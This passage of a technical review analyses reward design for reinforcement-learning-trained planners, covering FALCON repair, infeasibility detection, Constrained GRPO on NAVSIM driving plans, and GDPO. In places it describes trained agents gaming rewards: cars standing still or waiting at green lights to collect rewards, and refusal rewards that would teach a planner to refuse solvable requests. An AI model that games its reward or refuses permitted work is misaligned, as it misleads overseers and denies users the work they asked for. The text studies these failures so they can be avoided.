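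Doubling the deductions lowered first-attempt success by 5 points, although complete routes still ranked first. This can happen because larger deductions favour giving up early. Suppose a quick search succeeds half the time without any deduction, for an average reward of 0. To match it, a longer search that incurs the maximum deduction for calls must succeed 59% of the time if that maximum is 0.3, and 71% if it is 0.6. Zhu, Gan and colleagues likewise describe the agent as more conservative. The smaller differences in the table are less certain, because they amount to four or five molecules and the repeated tests appear to use one trained model per reward.

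Of 1,000 molecules unlike those in training, the agent solved 73.8% at the first attempt, compared with 68.5% for Retro-R1, an earlier language-model agent. With 500 calls allowed, the agent solved 84.4% of these molecules and 85.1% of the 190 difficult ones. PDVN, a conventional search method, solved 80.6% and 92.1% respectively.

Quality is measured less exactly in chemical synthesis than in routing. A script can count reaction steps, but a shorter synthesis is not always better. Zhu, Gan and colleagues acknowledge that the checks leave out yield, reaction conditions and unwanted by-products. Chemists they consulted found the routes generally reasonable, but nobody tested them in a laboratory.

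### FALCON: repairing plans after the model writes them

RetroAgent's software blocks invalid steps while the agent searches. A program can also correct a finished plan. The FALCON system, from *Hard Constraints Meet Soft Generation* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), uses both approaches on the same seven problems that Jiang and colleagues studied.

FALCON's first layer is a grammar, a set of rules for the form of an answer. Before the model picks each token, the software gives zero probability to every token that would break the rules. In a problem with 45 customers, the model cannot write "customer 46". A similar rule could stop a travel planner from naming a hotel outside its database. But the grammar does not check whether a customer appears twice or a van is overloaded.

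A repair program fixes those faults. In the travelling-salesman problem, it deletes repeated cities and inserts each missing one where it adds the least distance. In orienteering, it removes the stops that earn the smallest prize for the distance they add. For independent sets, it removes points until no two are linked.

Liu and colleagues prove that, with a suitable repair program, every output is feasible with probability 1. The proof is short because, by their definition, a suitable program must turn any answer into a feasible one. The guarantee therefore depends on whether each program does this. Read literally, their printed procedure for vehicle routing adds every customer to every van's route, and no later step removes the duplicates. The code presumably differs, since the reported solutions were all feasible.

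A second theorem limits the loss of quality:

$$f(\mathcal{R}(x))\;\le\;f(x)+L_f\,\alpha\,v(x)$$

Here v(x) measures how badly solution x violates the constraints, and 𝓡(x) is the repaired solution. The constant α limits how much the repair changes the solution per unit of violation, and L_f limits how much the objective f changes in response. Repairing a small violation should therefore change the objective only slightly. But the bound can be very loose. For cities in a unit square, it allows each missing city to add up to 2.83 to the route, about half the length of a good tour of 50 cities.

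### Training only on feasible answers

With repair in place, training can concentrate on quality. FALCON's method, called BOPO, samples eight solutions, discards the infeasible ones and compares each remaining solution y with the best one, y*. The loss is

$$-\frac{1}{K'-1}\sum_{y_i\ne y^*}\frac{\Delta_i}{\bar\Delta}\,\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^*)}{\pi(y_i)}\right)$$

K′ is the number of feasible solutions, Δ is how much worse a solution is than the best, and Δ̄ is the average of those differences. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, π is the model's probability of writing a solution, and β sets the strength of the preference. Minimising the loss makes the best solution more probable relative to the others.

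If three feasible routes are 100, 102 and 110 kilometres long, the other two are 2 and 10 kilometres longer than the best, an average of 6. Dividing each difference by this average gives the comparisons weights of 0.33 and 1.67, so the comparison with the worst route counts most. As in GRPO, only the relative sizes of the differences matter.

The table compares FALCON with the solver that Jiang and colleagues trained, using the best of eight answers from each.

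| Problem | Earlier solver, feasible (%) | Earlier solver, gap (%) | FALCON, feasible (%) | FALCON, gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman | 100 | 1.07 | 100 | 0.95 |
| Orienteering | 100 | 1.85 | 100 | 1.42 |
| Vehicle routing | 100 | 4.53 | 100 | 3.68 |
| Independent set | 94 | 1.04 | 100 | 0.87 |
| Vertex cover | 100 | 1.29 | 100 | 1.12 |
| Flow shop | 100 | 1.03 | 100 | 0.89 |
| Job shop | 100 | 8.20 | 100 | 7.15 |

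When the model wrote eight answers, discarding the infeasible ones was enough on six of the seven problems, without repair. Repair helps more clearly when the model writes only one answer. In vehicle routing, all of FALCON's single answers were feasible, with a gap of 5.37%, while only 80% of the earlier solver's were feasible, with a gap of 8.27%.

The comparison may involve problems of different sizes. Liu and colleagues list independent-set problems with 50 to 500 points and flow shops with 10 to 100 jobs, while the earlier tests used 10 to 100 points and 5 to 20 jobs. Yet their figures for the earlier solver are identical to those first reported.

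Their ablation separates repair from training:

| Version | Travelling salesman, feasible (%) | Gap (%) | Vehicle routing, feasible (%) | Gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 89 | 2.30 | 59 | 6.02 |
| Supervised training and repair | 100 | 2.18 | 100 | 5.72 |
| FALCON without BOPO | 100 | 1.85 | 100 | 5.89 |
| FALCON without repair | 94 | 0.89 | 85 | 3.41 |
| Full FALCON | 100 | 0.92 | 100 | 3.52 |

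Repair made every answer feasible without reinforcement learning, and the average gap did not increase. BOPO then accounted for most of the improvement in quality, which is consistent with the intended roles of the two methods.

Training only on feasible answers may have a drawback, because it gives no direct signal against infeasible ones. FALCON's job-shop schedules needed repair in at least 13% of cases, whereas the earlier solver's were all feasible after supervised training alone. Larger problems or more random sampling could also explain this difference, and Liu and colleagues report that BOPO generally produced more feasible answers than GRPO before repair.

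Repair takes less than 0.5% of the running time, but FALCON also samples more answers when the first ones disagree. For this adaptive version, Liu and colleagues report an average time of 6.3 seconds in one table and 20.3 seconds in another. The longer time is more credible because adaptive sampling draws at least eight answers, and drawing exactly eight takes 10.4 seconds.

The larger drawback is the engineering work. Each type of problem needs its own grammar and repair program, and adding a rule, such as delivery times, means changing the program. Solver-based travel planning has a similar limitation, because the solver enforces only the conditions someone has translated for it. Repair also depends on feasible solutions being easy to construct. Any order of cities makes a valid tour, and the program can move customers from an overloaded van to another. An itinerary on a tight budget may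 have no such simple correction.

### When no feasible solution exists

If a request has no feasible plan, no repair program can return one, and the right answer is to say that none exists. In *Infeasibility Aware Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to do this for two problems.

The first problem, minor-embedding, comes from quantum computing, where a user's network of variables has to be mapped onto a chip's sparse network of qubits. Each variable must occupy a connected chain of qubits, no two chains may overlap, and linked variables need chains that touch. Long chains are unreliable, so there is a maximum length. The second problem is to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points share a colour. In both problems, even finding out whether a solution exists can be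 very hard.

Training needs examples that are certainly impossible. Wang, Chen and colleagues used an exact solver and some quick tests. One test counts connections. If each qubit has at most d links, a chain of L qubits can connect to at most

$$L(d-2)+2$$

qubits outside it. With six links per qubit and chains of up to three, the limit is 14, so a variable with 15 connections proves that the request is impossible. Passing the test proves nothing, and the solver then has to decide.

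The model learned through supervised training, not reinforcement learning, from 10,000 labelled examples per problem, about half of which had no solution. For each request, it writes either a solution or a statement that none exists. In tests where the model gives eight answers, a script returns the best valid solution if there is one and otherwise takes a majority vote among the model's claims.

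| Model | Embedding: possible requests recognised (%) | Embedding: impossible requests recognised (%) | Colouring: possible requests recognised (%) | Colouring: impossible requests recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 61.2 | 95.8 | 5.9 | 99.8 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 55.0 | 100 | 28.3 | 100 |
| Trained model, one answer | 98.0 | 99.0 | 83.8 | 82.3 |
| Trained model, eight answers | 100 | 99.8 | 95.8 | 81.9 |

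GPT-5.2, which newer models have since replaced, recognised nearly every impossible request, mainly because it labelled so many requests impossible. The trained model was more balanced. But finding a solution is much harder than recognising that one exists. With eight answers per request, the trained model produced a valid embedding for only 23.4% of possible requests and a valid colouring for 6.8%.

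The trained model's faulty solutions were still useful as starting points. Feasibility Jump, a search program that changes one variable at a time to reduce violations, solved 91.4% of possible embeddings within 30 seconds when it started from the model's best attempt, compared with 87.2% from a random start. For colouring, starting from the model's best attempt raised the share solved from 95.0% to 98.6% and cut the average time from 2.1 seconds to 1.0.

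The recognition rates may not hold on other data. On embedding problems drawn from a different distribution, the share of impossible requests that the model recognised fell from 99.8% to 75.6%. Impossible requests may also make up less than half of real requests. If 5% of 1,000 colouring requests were impossible, the trained model would correctly reject about 41 impossible ones and wrongly reject about 40 possible ones.

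A user can check a proposed solution with a script, but a claim that no solution exists is only a prediction. Gurobi can prove that no solution exists, though it did so within a minute for only 17.2% of the impossible embeddings.

A reward that gives credit for correct refusals could teach a planner to refuse too often. Suppose a feasible plan and a correct refusal each earn 1, and everything else earns 0. If a request has a 30% chance of being impossible and the planner solves 23% of possible requests, attempting a plan earns 0.16 on average and refusing earns 0.30. Training would favour refusal, although 70% of such requests have a solution. With these numbers, a penalty of more than about 0.2 for each wrong refusal would make attempting a plan earn more on average than refusing.

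## Constrained GRPO: driving plans under gates, weights and adjustable penalties

Designers rarely have the numbers they need to set a penalty by hand. For example, the right penalty for a wrong refusal depends on how many requests are impossible and how many of the others the planner can solve, and the second number changes as the planner improves. Deciding how many violations are acceptable is easier. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, by Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, presents a version of GRPO in which the designer sets that limit and training adjusts the penalty to meet it. The paper compares this method with a strict gate and several weighted sums on driving plans.

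### A limit on violations instead of a fixed weight

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task. It consists of situations, actions, the probabilities of moving from one situation to another, and a reward. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost for each constraint and a limit on the average cost. If J_R is the average reward of planner π, J_k its average cost for constraint k and d_k the limit, the problem is

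$$\max_{\pi}\ J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_k(\pi)\le d_k\ \text{ for every } k$$

This is the constrained problem from *HiMAP-Travel* with a separate tolerance for each constraint. Girgis and colleagues set the cost to 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, so the average cost is the violation rate, and a tolerance of 0.01 permits violations in 1% of cases. If the cost were overspending in dollars, a tolerance of $10 would allow a planner to exceed the budget by $1,000 on one request in a hundred.

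A Lagrange multiplier λ_k turns each limit into a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \ J_R(\pi)-\sum_k \lambda_k\left(J_k(\pi)-d_k\right)$$

The planner's updates try to raise this quantity, and the multipliers' updates try to lower it. After each batch of plans, the multiplier changes according to

$$\lambda_k\leftarrow\max\left(0,\ \lambda_k+\eta\,(\hat J_k-d_k)\right)$$

where Ĵ_k is the violation rate in the batch and η is a step size. The penalty grows while violations exceed the limit and shrinks while they stay below it.

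In the Myrtle Beach example, the ambitious way of answering invents a guesthouse 30% of the time, and it earns the same average reward as the cautious way when the penalty is 2.67. Suppose the limit on violations is 5%, the step size is 0.1 and the planner switches immediately to whichever way earns more. Below 2.67 it is ambitious, and each update raises the penalty by 0.1 × (0.30 − 0.05) = 0.025. Above 2.67 it is cautious, and each update lowers the penalty by 0.005. It therefore makes five cautious updates for every ambitious one, and its violation rate averages 5%. However, the limit holds only on average in this example, so a developer who stops training during an ambitious phase gets a planner that violates the constraint 30% of the time.

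Girgis and colleagues also convert the multipliers into shares that, together with the weight of the main reward, add up to 1:

$$\lambda_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_R}+\sum_j e^{z_j}},\qquad \lambda_R=1-\sum_k\lambda_k$$

Training adjusts the numbers z. When one constraint's share grows, the other shares shrink, so a constraint that the planner keeps breaking can dominate training almost completely.

In theory, alternating between the two kinds of update converges, although slowly, if Slater's condition holds. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* gives this condition, which roughly requires that some policy can meet every limit with room to spare. The result applies to the formula above, which GRPO doesn't follow exactly because it rescales rewards within each group.

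### Adding before or after normalisation

The obvious way to use multipliers with GRPO is to add the reward and the penalties together and normalise the sum. Girgis and colleagues show that the multipliers then lose their intended meaning. Take one reward R and one violation indicator C, with the combined score

$$S=\lambda_R R-\lambda_C C$$

Let Z_R and Z_C be the two components after normalisation within the group, so that R minus its mean equals σ_R Z_R, where σ_R is the standard deviation of R. GRPO's advantage is S minus its mean, divided by its own standard deviation σ_S, which gives

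$$A=\frac{\lambda_R\sigma_R}{\sigma_S}\,Z_R-\frac{\lambda_C\sigma_C}{\sigma_S}\,Z_C,\qquad \sigma_S^2=\lambda_R^2\sigma_R^2+\lambda_C^2\sigma_C^2-2\lambda_R\lambda_C\operatorname{Cov}(R,C)$$

The effective weight of a component is therefore λσ/σ_S instead of λ. It depends on how much the component happens to vary among the sampled plans and on how the components vary together. The alternative is to normalise each component first and then combine them:

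$$A=\lambda_R Z_R-\lambda_C Z_C$$

Suppose a driving planner samples four paths with progress scores of 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. In one scene, the fastest path leaves the road. In another, all four stay on the road. The table shows the effective weights after summing first, and the advantage of the fastest path under each method.

| Fastest path | Weights set (progress, road) | Effective weights, summed first | Advantage, summed first | Advantage, normalised first |
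|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the road | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.76, 1.46 | −1.52 | −0.20 |
| Leaves the road | 0.05, 0.95 | 0.03, 1.02 | −1.73 | −1.58 |
| Stays on the road | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 | 1.34 | 0.67 |
| Stays on the road | 0.05, 0.95 | 1, 0 | 1.34 | 0.07 |

In the first scene, summing the terms before normalizing gives the violation indicator more influence than progress even at equal weights, because its standard deviation is 0.43 and that of progress is only 0.22. Raising the weight on the road constraint to 0.95 then has little effect, because the advantage in a group of four cannot fall below −1.73.

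In the second scene, raising the weight has no effect. The violation indicator doesn't vary, so only progress contributes to σ_S, and dividing by σ_S cancels the weight on progress. Training therefore pushes the planner towards the fastest path at full strength, even though the designer gave progress very little weight. If the software normalises before applying the weights, the same change in weights cuts that push from 0.67 to 0.07.

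Groups without violations become more common as a planner improves. At a violation rate of 1%, about 85% of groups of 16 would have no violations, even if violations were independent. Summing first therefore works worst as the planner approaches its limit.

Normalising first does not by itself penalise violations more strictly. With equal weights, the path that leaves the road gets −0.20, which is still better than the −0.38 for the slowest safe path. The adjustable multiplier has to correct this, and it can because raising it now changes the advantages. The penalty for each violation still depends on how many paths in the group break the rule. In a group of 16, a lone violation has a normalised cost of 3.87, but if half the group breaks the rule, each violation has a normalised cost of 1.

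*MO-GRPO* (2025) and GDPO also normalise first. *MO-GRPO* proposed this because GRPO can improve one objective at the expense of the rest. *Faithful GRPO* (2026), which trains models to reason about the positions of objects in images, explains why normalising isn't enough to enforce a limit. With fixed weights, training settles on the trade-off they imply, and nothing pushes it towards the permitted violation rate. It therefore uses adjustable multipliers as well.

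Girgis and colleagues first compared the two orders in a simple game. An agent crosses a 10 × 10 grid, in which 20% of the squares are lava, to reach a goal, and must stop occasionally to recharge its battery. When they summed first, even a lava weight of 0.01 nearly eliminated visits to lava. When they normalised first, visits fell gradually as the weight rose, and the agent reached the goal more often.

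They then set limits of 1% on lava and on low battery and trained each version five times. The version that summed first drove both rates close to zero early and kept them there, but its learning was less stable. The version that normalised first let the rates rise towards the limits, which left it freer to reach the goal. The agent earns a reward only at the goal, so when every attempt in a group succeeds or every attempt fails, the penalties alone determine the advantages, regardless of their weights. Summing first can therefore enforce a constraint too strongly as well as too weakly.

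### The driving test

The main experiment uses NAVSIM-v2, a driving benchmark built from recorded drives. The planner sees a road scene and proposes a path for the next four seconds, and a simulator works out what would happen. Four hard checks test whether the car avoids causing a collision (NC), stays on the drivable area (DAC), drives in the right direction (DDC) and obeys traffic lights (TLC). The benchmark combines them with five soft measures:

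$$\text{score}=\text{NC}\cdot\text{DAC}\cdot\text{DDC}\cdot\text{TLC}\cdot\frac{5\,\text{progress}+5\,\text{time to collision}+2\,\text{comfort}+2\,\text{consistency}+2\,\text{lane keeping}}{16}$$

Time to collision measures the safety margin, and consistency compares successive plans. The benchmark score is a strict gate, because a plan that fails any hard check scores 0 unless the human driver in the recording broke the same rule.

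The planner is Qwen2.5-VL 3B, a 3-billion-parameter model that reads images and text and writes the path as text. Girgis and colleagues first taught it to imitate recorded drives, including 92,000 NAVSIM scenes. They then used about 11,000 other scenes for reinforcement learning, with 16 plans per group.

The strict-gate version uses the benchmark score directly as its reward. The fixed-sum versions use a weighted sum of the collision, road and direction checks and the average of the soft measures. The four weights are either 0.25 each or "informed" values of 0.1, 0.8, 0.05 and 0.05, which emphasise the road check because leaving the road was the starting model's most common violation. The constrained versions maximise the soft average while limiting violations of each of the three checks to 1%. Only the strict gate includes a check for traffic lights, which the planner almost always obeyed.

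Stage 1 of the test has 450 difficult recorded scenes. Stage 2 has 5,462 artificial scenes that start the car in a slightly wrong position or direction, so it has to recover.

| Training | Stage 1 score | Stage 2 score |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| Strict gate | 0.612 | 0.381 |
| Equal weights, summed first | 0.445 | 0.347 |
| Equal weights, normalised first | 0.490 | 0.370 |
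| Informed weights, summed first | 0.463 | 0.350 |
| Informed weights, normalised first | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| Constrained, summed first | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Constrained, normalised first (proposed method) | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.737 | 0.536 |

Only the versions with adjustable penalties beat the starting model on Stage 1. Normalising before summing improved the score in every pair, but in the constrained pair on Stage 1 it added only 0.031, much less than the adjustable penalties added. It made a larger difference on Stage 2, where the constrained version that summed first scored slightly below the starting model.

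PPO-Lagrangian combines the same kind of adjustable penalty with Proximal Policy Optimization. It did slightly worse than the proposed method on Stage 1 and slightly better on Stage 2, which suggests that the benefit comes mainly from the adjustable penalties rather than from GRPO itself. The GRPO version is simpler, though, because it needs no second model to predict rewards and costs.

*CodeWAM* (2026) explains that the official evaluator multiplies the two stages' scores scene by scene and gives more weight to Stage 2 scenes that start near where the planner's own Stage 1 path ended. Before the weights are scaled to add up to 1, a scene that starts half a metre from that point gets 29% of the weight of one that starts exactly there, and a scene one metre away gets less than 1%. The benchmark's official combined score therefore can't be found by simply multiplying the overall scores of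 the two stages.

### Which constraints improved, and what they cost

The table breaks down five of the Stage 1 results. Progress is relative to a rule-based planner, which scores 1. The last column is the average distance from the human driver's path over the four seconds.

| Training | No collision (%) | On the road (%) | Right direction (%) | Progress | Distance from human path (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
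| Before reinforcement learning | 95.3 | 78.9 | 97.8 | 0.836 | 2.5 |
| Strict gate | 89.7 | 80.0 | 94.7 | 0.944 | 6.9 |
| Equal weights, summed first | 89.1 | 62.5 | 87.6 | 0.968 | 9.1 |
| Constrained, summed first | 95.5 | 88.7 | 98.7 | 0.868 | 3.3 |
| Constrained, normalised first | 95.7 | 92.8 | 98.9 | 0.796 | 3.4 |

On Stage 1, most of the proposed method's gain came from staying on the road, which rose by 13.9 points, while progress fell by 0.04. On Stage 2, staying on the road rose from 75.6% to 83.0% and avoiding collisions from 80.0% to 85.3%, while progress fell by only 0.015. The equal-weight sum, by contrast, produced the most progress in the table on Stage 1, but its planner left the road in more than a third of the scenes.

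The trade-off condition for weighted sums doesn't explain that failure. With equal weights, leaving the road lowers the reward by 0.25, while all five soft measures together add at most 0.25 and progress alone adds at most 0.08, so no gain in progress could make up for leaving the road. With the informed weights, leaving the road lowers the reward by 0.8 and progress adds at most 0.016, yet the version that summed first stayed on the road in only 64.3% of scenes.

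Normalisation is a better explanation. In a training scene where all 16 paths pass the hard checks, faster paths get large positive advantages, so the planner learns to drive faster. On the difficult test scenes, driving faster may take it off the road. When Girgis and colleagues normalised first and used the informed weights, which give the soft measures only 5% of the total weight, the planner stayed on the road in 76.5% of scenes and progress rose only to 0.890.

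The multipliers show a similar effect during training. In the constrained version that summed first, the weight on staying on the road approached its maximum and the weight on the soft reward approached zero, but the planner never met the limit for staying on the road. Its progress kept rising, then slowly declined late in training. In the version that normalised first, staying on the road improved within about 1,000 steps. Collisions became more frequent around step 2,500, and the weight on avoiding them rose sharply.

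This explanation is incomplete, because summing first still gave a score of 0.743 with adjustable penalties. One possible reason is the tiny constant that GRPO software usually adds to the denominator. When the reward's weight is close to zero, the combined score hardly varies within a group without violations, so the constant can shrink the advantages.

### Whether the gate removed the learning signal

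Girgis and colleagues attribute the gate's poor results to the fact that it is multiplicative. Any violation sets the whole reward to 0, so a plan that fails one check gets the same reward as a plan that fails three, and training can't shift emphasis from one constraint to another.

The gate discards that information, but the planner still had many successes to learn from. Its starting score was 0.651, and no plan can score more than 1, so at least 65% of its Stage 1 plans passed every check. If the training scenes were no harder, few groups of 16 would have contained only failures, except in exceptionally difficult scenes.

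The model appears to have had a signal to learn from, since without one it would barely have changed. Training with the gate raised progress from 0.836 to 0.944 and increased the distance between the planned paths and the human ones from 2.5 to 6.9 metres. The planner evidently learned to drive faster, and collisions became more common. In groups where every plan passes, a gate is as vulnerable to rescaling as a sum.

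Rawal, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found more direct evidence for this in *NoRD*. They trained the same Qwen2.5-VL 3B model on the score from the first version of NAVSIM, which also multiplies its safety checks by a weighted average. After imitation learning on 80,000 examples, the model scored 76.66 out of 100. GRPO raised this to only 77.18, while Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, raised it to 85.62.

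Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives small score differences between safe paths as much influence as a crash. Without the division, advantages are ±0.45 in a group where half the paths score 0.9 and the other half crash and score 0, but only ±0.02 in a group of safe paths where half score 0.94 and half score 0.90.

Rawal and colleagues observed this pattern in training. GRPO improved scenes where the model already did well, but hardly changed those with average scores between 0.2 and 0.65, where some attempts succeeded and others failed. Dr. GRPO did better than GRPO on every component of the score except progress. This matches the other experiment, where the gated planner's progress rose and its safety fell. Dr. GRPO also used a different clipping rule and no penalty for moving away from the starting model, so removing the division may not account for the entire gain. But both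 runs used a gated reward, so the gate alone can't explain why GRPO failed.

GRPO can also succeed with a gate. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *GWMDriveVLA*, compared three pairs of driving models, before and after GRPO, on a gated score. GRPO raised the scores by 4.1 to 4.8 points out of 100 on 12,146 ordinary scenes. Between 52% and 57% of the gain came from scenes where the score rose from zero, so the planners did learn to pass the hard checks. Those planners generate paths by a different method, diffusion. In the models that Fu and colleagues trained themselves, a small term in the objective also kept the planners close to one trained by imitation, which could prevent the drift towards speed.

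The results also depend on the choice of test scenes. On the difficult NAVSIM-v2 scenes, Fu and colleagues found no clear change after training with the gate. One model gained 1.8 points (95% interval −1.5 to 5.6) and another lost 0.9 (−4.6 to 3.1). This may be partly because the test score includes measures missing from the training reward. One is consistency between successive plans, which fell from above 85 to below 30 in these models on ordinary scenes. TourPlanner's gate similarly left out the budget check.

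Whether a gate beats a sum can also depend on training settings. Girgis and colleagues compare their gate to the reward used to train a simulated car in *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025), which is unrelated to the travel planner CARL. At each moment, the car earns the share of the route it has just completed, multiplied by factors below 1 for faults such as speeding. A collision ends the drive. *CaRL* tests this reward against a sum of separate rewards for speed, position and direction. The table gives average driving scores out of 100 over five training runs, with standard deviations. The batch size is the number of samples in each update.

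| Reward | Batch of 256 | Batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of separate rewards | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| Route completion with multiplied penalties | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

With small batches, the sum did better because it gave the car more guidance. With large batches, the car trained on the sum often did not drive, since standing still already earned the rewards for position and direction. Some cars waited at green lights until they turned red, because stopping at a red light earned a reward for having the right speed.

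The *CaRL* reward is less strict than the gate in the other driving test, because a car that crashes keeps most of the reward it has already earned. Jaeger and colleagues warn against setting a factor to 0 for faults that a policy can't avoid early in training, such as a jerky ride, because the car would then earn nothing. Their experiments used Proximal Policy Optimization, so they provide little evidence about GRPO's rescaling, but they show that a comparison at only one batch size can lead to the wrong conclusion.

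In the comparison by Girgis and colleagues, the strict gate still beat the equal-weight sum by 0.167 on Stage 1, just as TourPlanner's smooth gate beat plain addition. But the strict gate scored lower than the starting model and every version with an adjustable penalty. It also scored slightly lower than the version with informed weights that normalised first. None of these comparisons shows how the gate would do without dividing by the standard deviation.

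### How precise the scores are

Girgis and colleagues give no error bars for the driving scores. Because the scores lie between 0 and 1, the standard error formula for pass rates gives an upper limit on their standard error. The 450 Stage 1 scenes form 225 pairs of nearby moments from the same drives, so counting each pair as one scene is safer. The standard error of the difference between two versions is then at most about 0.045, and smaller if the versions tend to succeed and fail on the same scenes.

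By that measure, the proposed method's gain of 0.123 over the starting model is too large to attribute to the choice of scenes. The gate's loss of 0.039 could be chance, as could the 0.031 difference between summing first and normalising first in the constrained versions. But the evidence for normalising first is stronger than that one difference, because it helped in all three pairs on both stages and the same result appeared in the gridworld over five runs.

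Training the same planner again could also change its score. When Fu and colleagues repeated GRPO with a second random seed, the score changed by less than 0.1 points out of 100. But in *CaRL*, the standard deviation between runs ranged from 2 to 11 points. The 3-billion-parameter planner's score might vary by a similar amount to either, and it would take repeated runs to find out.

### What a 1% limit guarantees

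The limit applies to the average violation rate on the training scenes. On the Stage 1 test scenes, the proposed method's planner left the road 7.2% of the time, caused a collision 4.3% of the time and drove in the wrong direction 1.1% of the time. On Stage 2, the rates were 17.0%, 14.7% and 10.3%. Higher rates are expected because these scenes are deliberately difficult, but a developer can't assume that a limit set in training will hold on other scenes.

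Three separate limits of 1% also allow up to 3% of plans to break at least one rule. Even 1% is too much for a real car. A half-hour drive contains 450 four-second stretches, so a collision in 1% of them would mean four or five crashes per trip. A company might accept a 1% rate for itineraries with a wrong opening time.

A limit also has to be one the model can meet. When Girgis and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, they therefore set higher correctness limits for larger models, with a minimum of 75% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 90% for a 3-billion one and 95% for a 7-billion one. They also required answers to follow the format and to be whole numbers 99% of the time. The models met all these limits on the training problems. Performance shifted slightly on the test problems for both Constrained GRPO and PPO-Lagrangian.

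If the model can't meet a limit, that limit's multiplier keeps growing. Because the weights add up to 1, the reward and the other constraints are then left with almost no weight, and Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that the model could stop improving on them. They suggest tightening the limits gradually during training, but haven't tested this.

### From four-second paths to itineraries

Like a travel planner, the driving planner writes its plan as text. The analysis of effective weights also applies to travel planners, because it depends only on how GRPO normalises rewards. If a travel planner were trained on a sum of feasibility and route length, GRPO would push it towards shorter routes at the same full strength whenever all its sampled itineraries were feasible.

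The size of the gains is less likely to carry over. The driving planner already passed each hard check in at least 79% of Stage 1 scenes before reinforcement learning, and its main fault was continuous, since a path can drift off the road by a few centimetres. Fu and colleagues found 143 scenes in which the best and worst of six sampled paths stayed within a metre of each other but scored at least 50 points apart. In such scenes, a small correction is enough to fix the worst path, whereas a plan with an invented hotel has no equivalent small correction.

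Travel planners are also much further from a 1% violation rate. Wu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model still fails on more than a third of TravelPlanner requests. With a 1% limit, the multipliers would keep rising during training, and the weight on quality would fall towards zero for every plan, including the feasible ones. A gate applies to each plan separately, so it would still reward quality in the plans that pass. A designer who preferred multipliers could start with a limit of, say, 40% and lower it as the planner improved.

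## Conditional rewards tested on reasoning, coding and instruction following

An answer to a mathematics problem must be correct, and code must pass its tests. Among answers that meet these requirements, shorter ones are better because they take less time and computation to write. A designer can add a reward for brevity to the reward for correctness, or make the brevity reward conditional so that only correct answers earn it. A conditional reward is a strict gate on one term of the sum. Several teams have trained the same model with both kinds of reward, but few teams working on travel planners have done so.

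### Different rewards, same advantage

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a loss of information in GRPO. Suppose a model writes two answers, and each can earn one point for correctness and one for brevity. If the first answer earns nothing and the second earns one point, GRPO rescales their rewards to advantages of −1 and 1. The advantages are the same if the second answer earns both points, so training reinforces meeting both goals no more strongly than meeting one.

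Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO) normalises each reward before adding them, as Constrained GRPO does. The second answer then gets an advantage of 2 if it earns both points and 1 if it earns one. GDPO then rescales the advantages across the whole batch so that extra rewards do not make the updates larger. Without this rescaling, some training runs failed to converge.

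Normalising each reward separately does not recover every difference between answers. Liu and colleagues give an example of three answers that each earn one point, two of them for the first goal and one for the second, and write that GDPO would give them nonzero advantages. With equal weights, the advantages would be zero, because the two normalised rewards are opposites and cancel out. *BalCapRL* (2026), which applies the idea to image captions, proves a weaker result, that answers with equal totals do not in general get equal advantages.

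Suppose a planner produces four itineraries, of which two are feasible but dull, one is attractive but infeasible, and one is neither feasible nor attractive. If an itinerary earns one point for being feasible and one for being attractive, the first three earn one point each, and GRPO gives each of them an advantage of 0.58. GDPO gives 0.42 to each feasible itinerary and 0.73 to the attractive one, because success at the rarer goal counts for more. This weighting helps feasibility while feasible plans are scarce and works against it once they are common.

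Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools in a fixed format, with five runs per method. GDPO produced moderate gains, raising average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and the share of correctly formatted answers from 76.3% to 80.7%. They also tried subtracting the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation. This change had accompanied a large improvement in the *NoRD* driving planner, but here it left the model with no correctly formatted answers after training. One possible reason is that the correctness reward, which ranged from −3 to 3, outweighed the format reward, which ranged only from 0 to 1. *NoRD* used a single gated score, which avoids this problem.

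Other teams have since adopted separate normalisation. *LightningRL* (2026), which rewards correctness and speed, found that normalising separately reduced the share of answer pairs with nearly equal advantages. *AesCode* (2026) uses GDPO with seven rewards for generated code and normalises each reward only over the answers it applies to. A travel planner could use the same rule to compare route lengths only among feasible plans.

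### Conditioning compared with a lower weight

If a model sacrifices correctness to shorten its answers, a designer can lower the weight on brevity or make the brevity reward conditional. The table shows GRPO's advantages for four answers when correctness earns one point and brevity earns one point multiplied by the weight.

| Answer | Added, weight 1 | Added, weight 0.5 | Conditional, weight 1 |
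|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 1.41 | 1.34 | 1.51 |
| Correct and long | 0 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Wrong and short | 0 | −0.45 | −0.90 |
| Wrong and long | −1.41 | −1.34 | −0.90 |

With a weight of 1, a short wrong answer ties with a long correct one. Halving the weight puts these four answers in the right order. But if all four answers were wrong and two of them were short, the short ones would get an advantage of 1 at any weight, because GRPO would rescale the difference in reward for length, the only difference left. The conditional reward would give all four the same score, so the model would not learn to write shorter wrong answers.

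Liu and colleagues tested both remedies on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. They trained it on competition mathematics with a limit of 4,000 tokens per answer and groups of 16. Before this training, it averaged 68.0% accuracy on five mathematics tests and exceeded the limit in 54.2% of answers. The table shows the averages afterwards.

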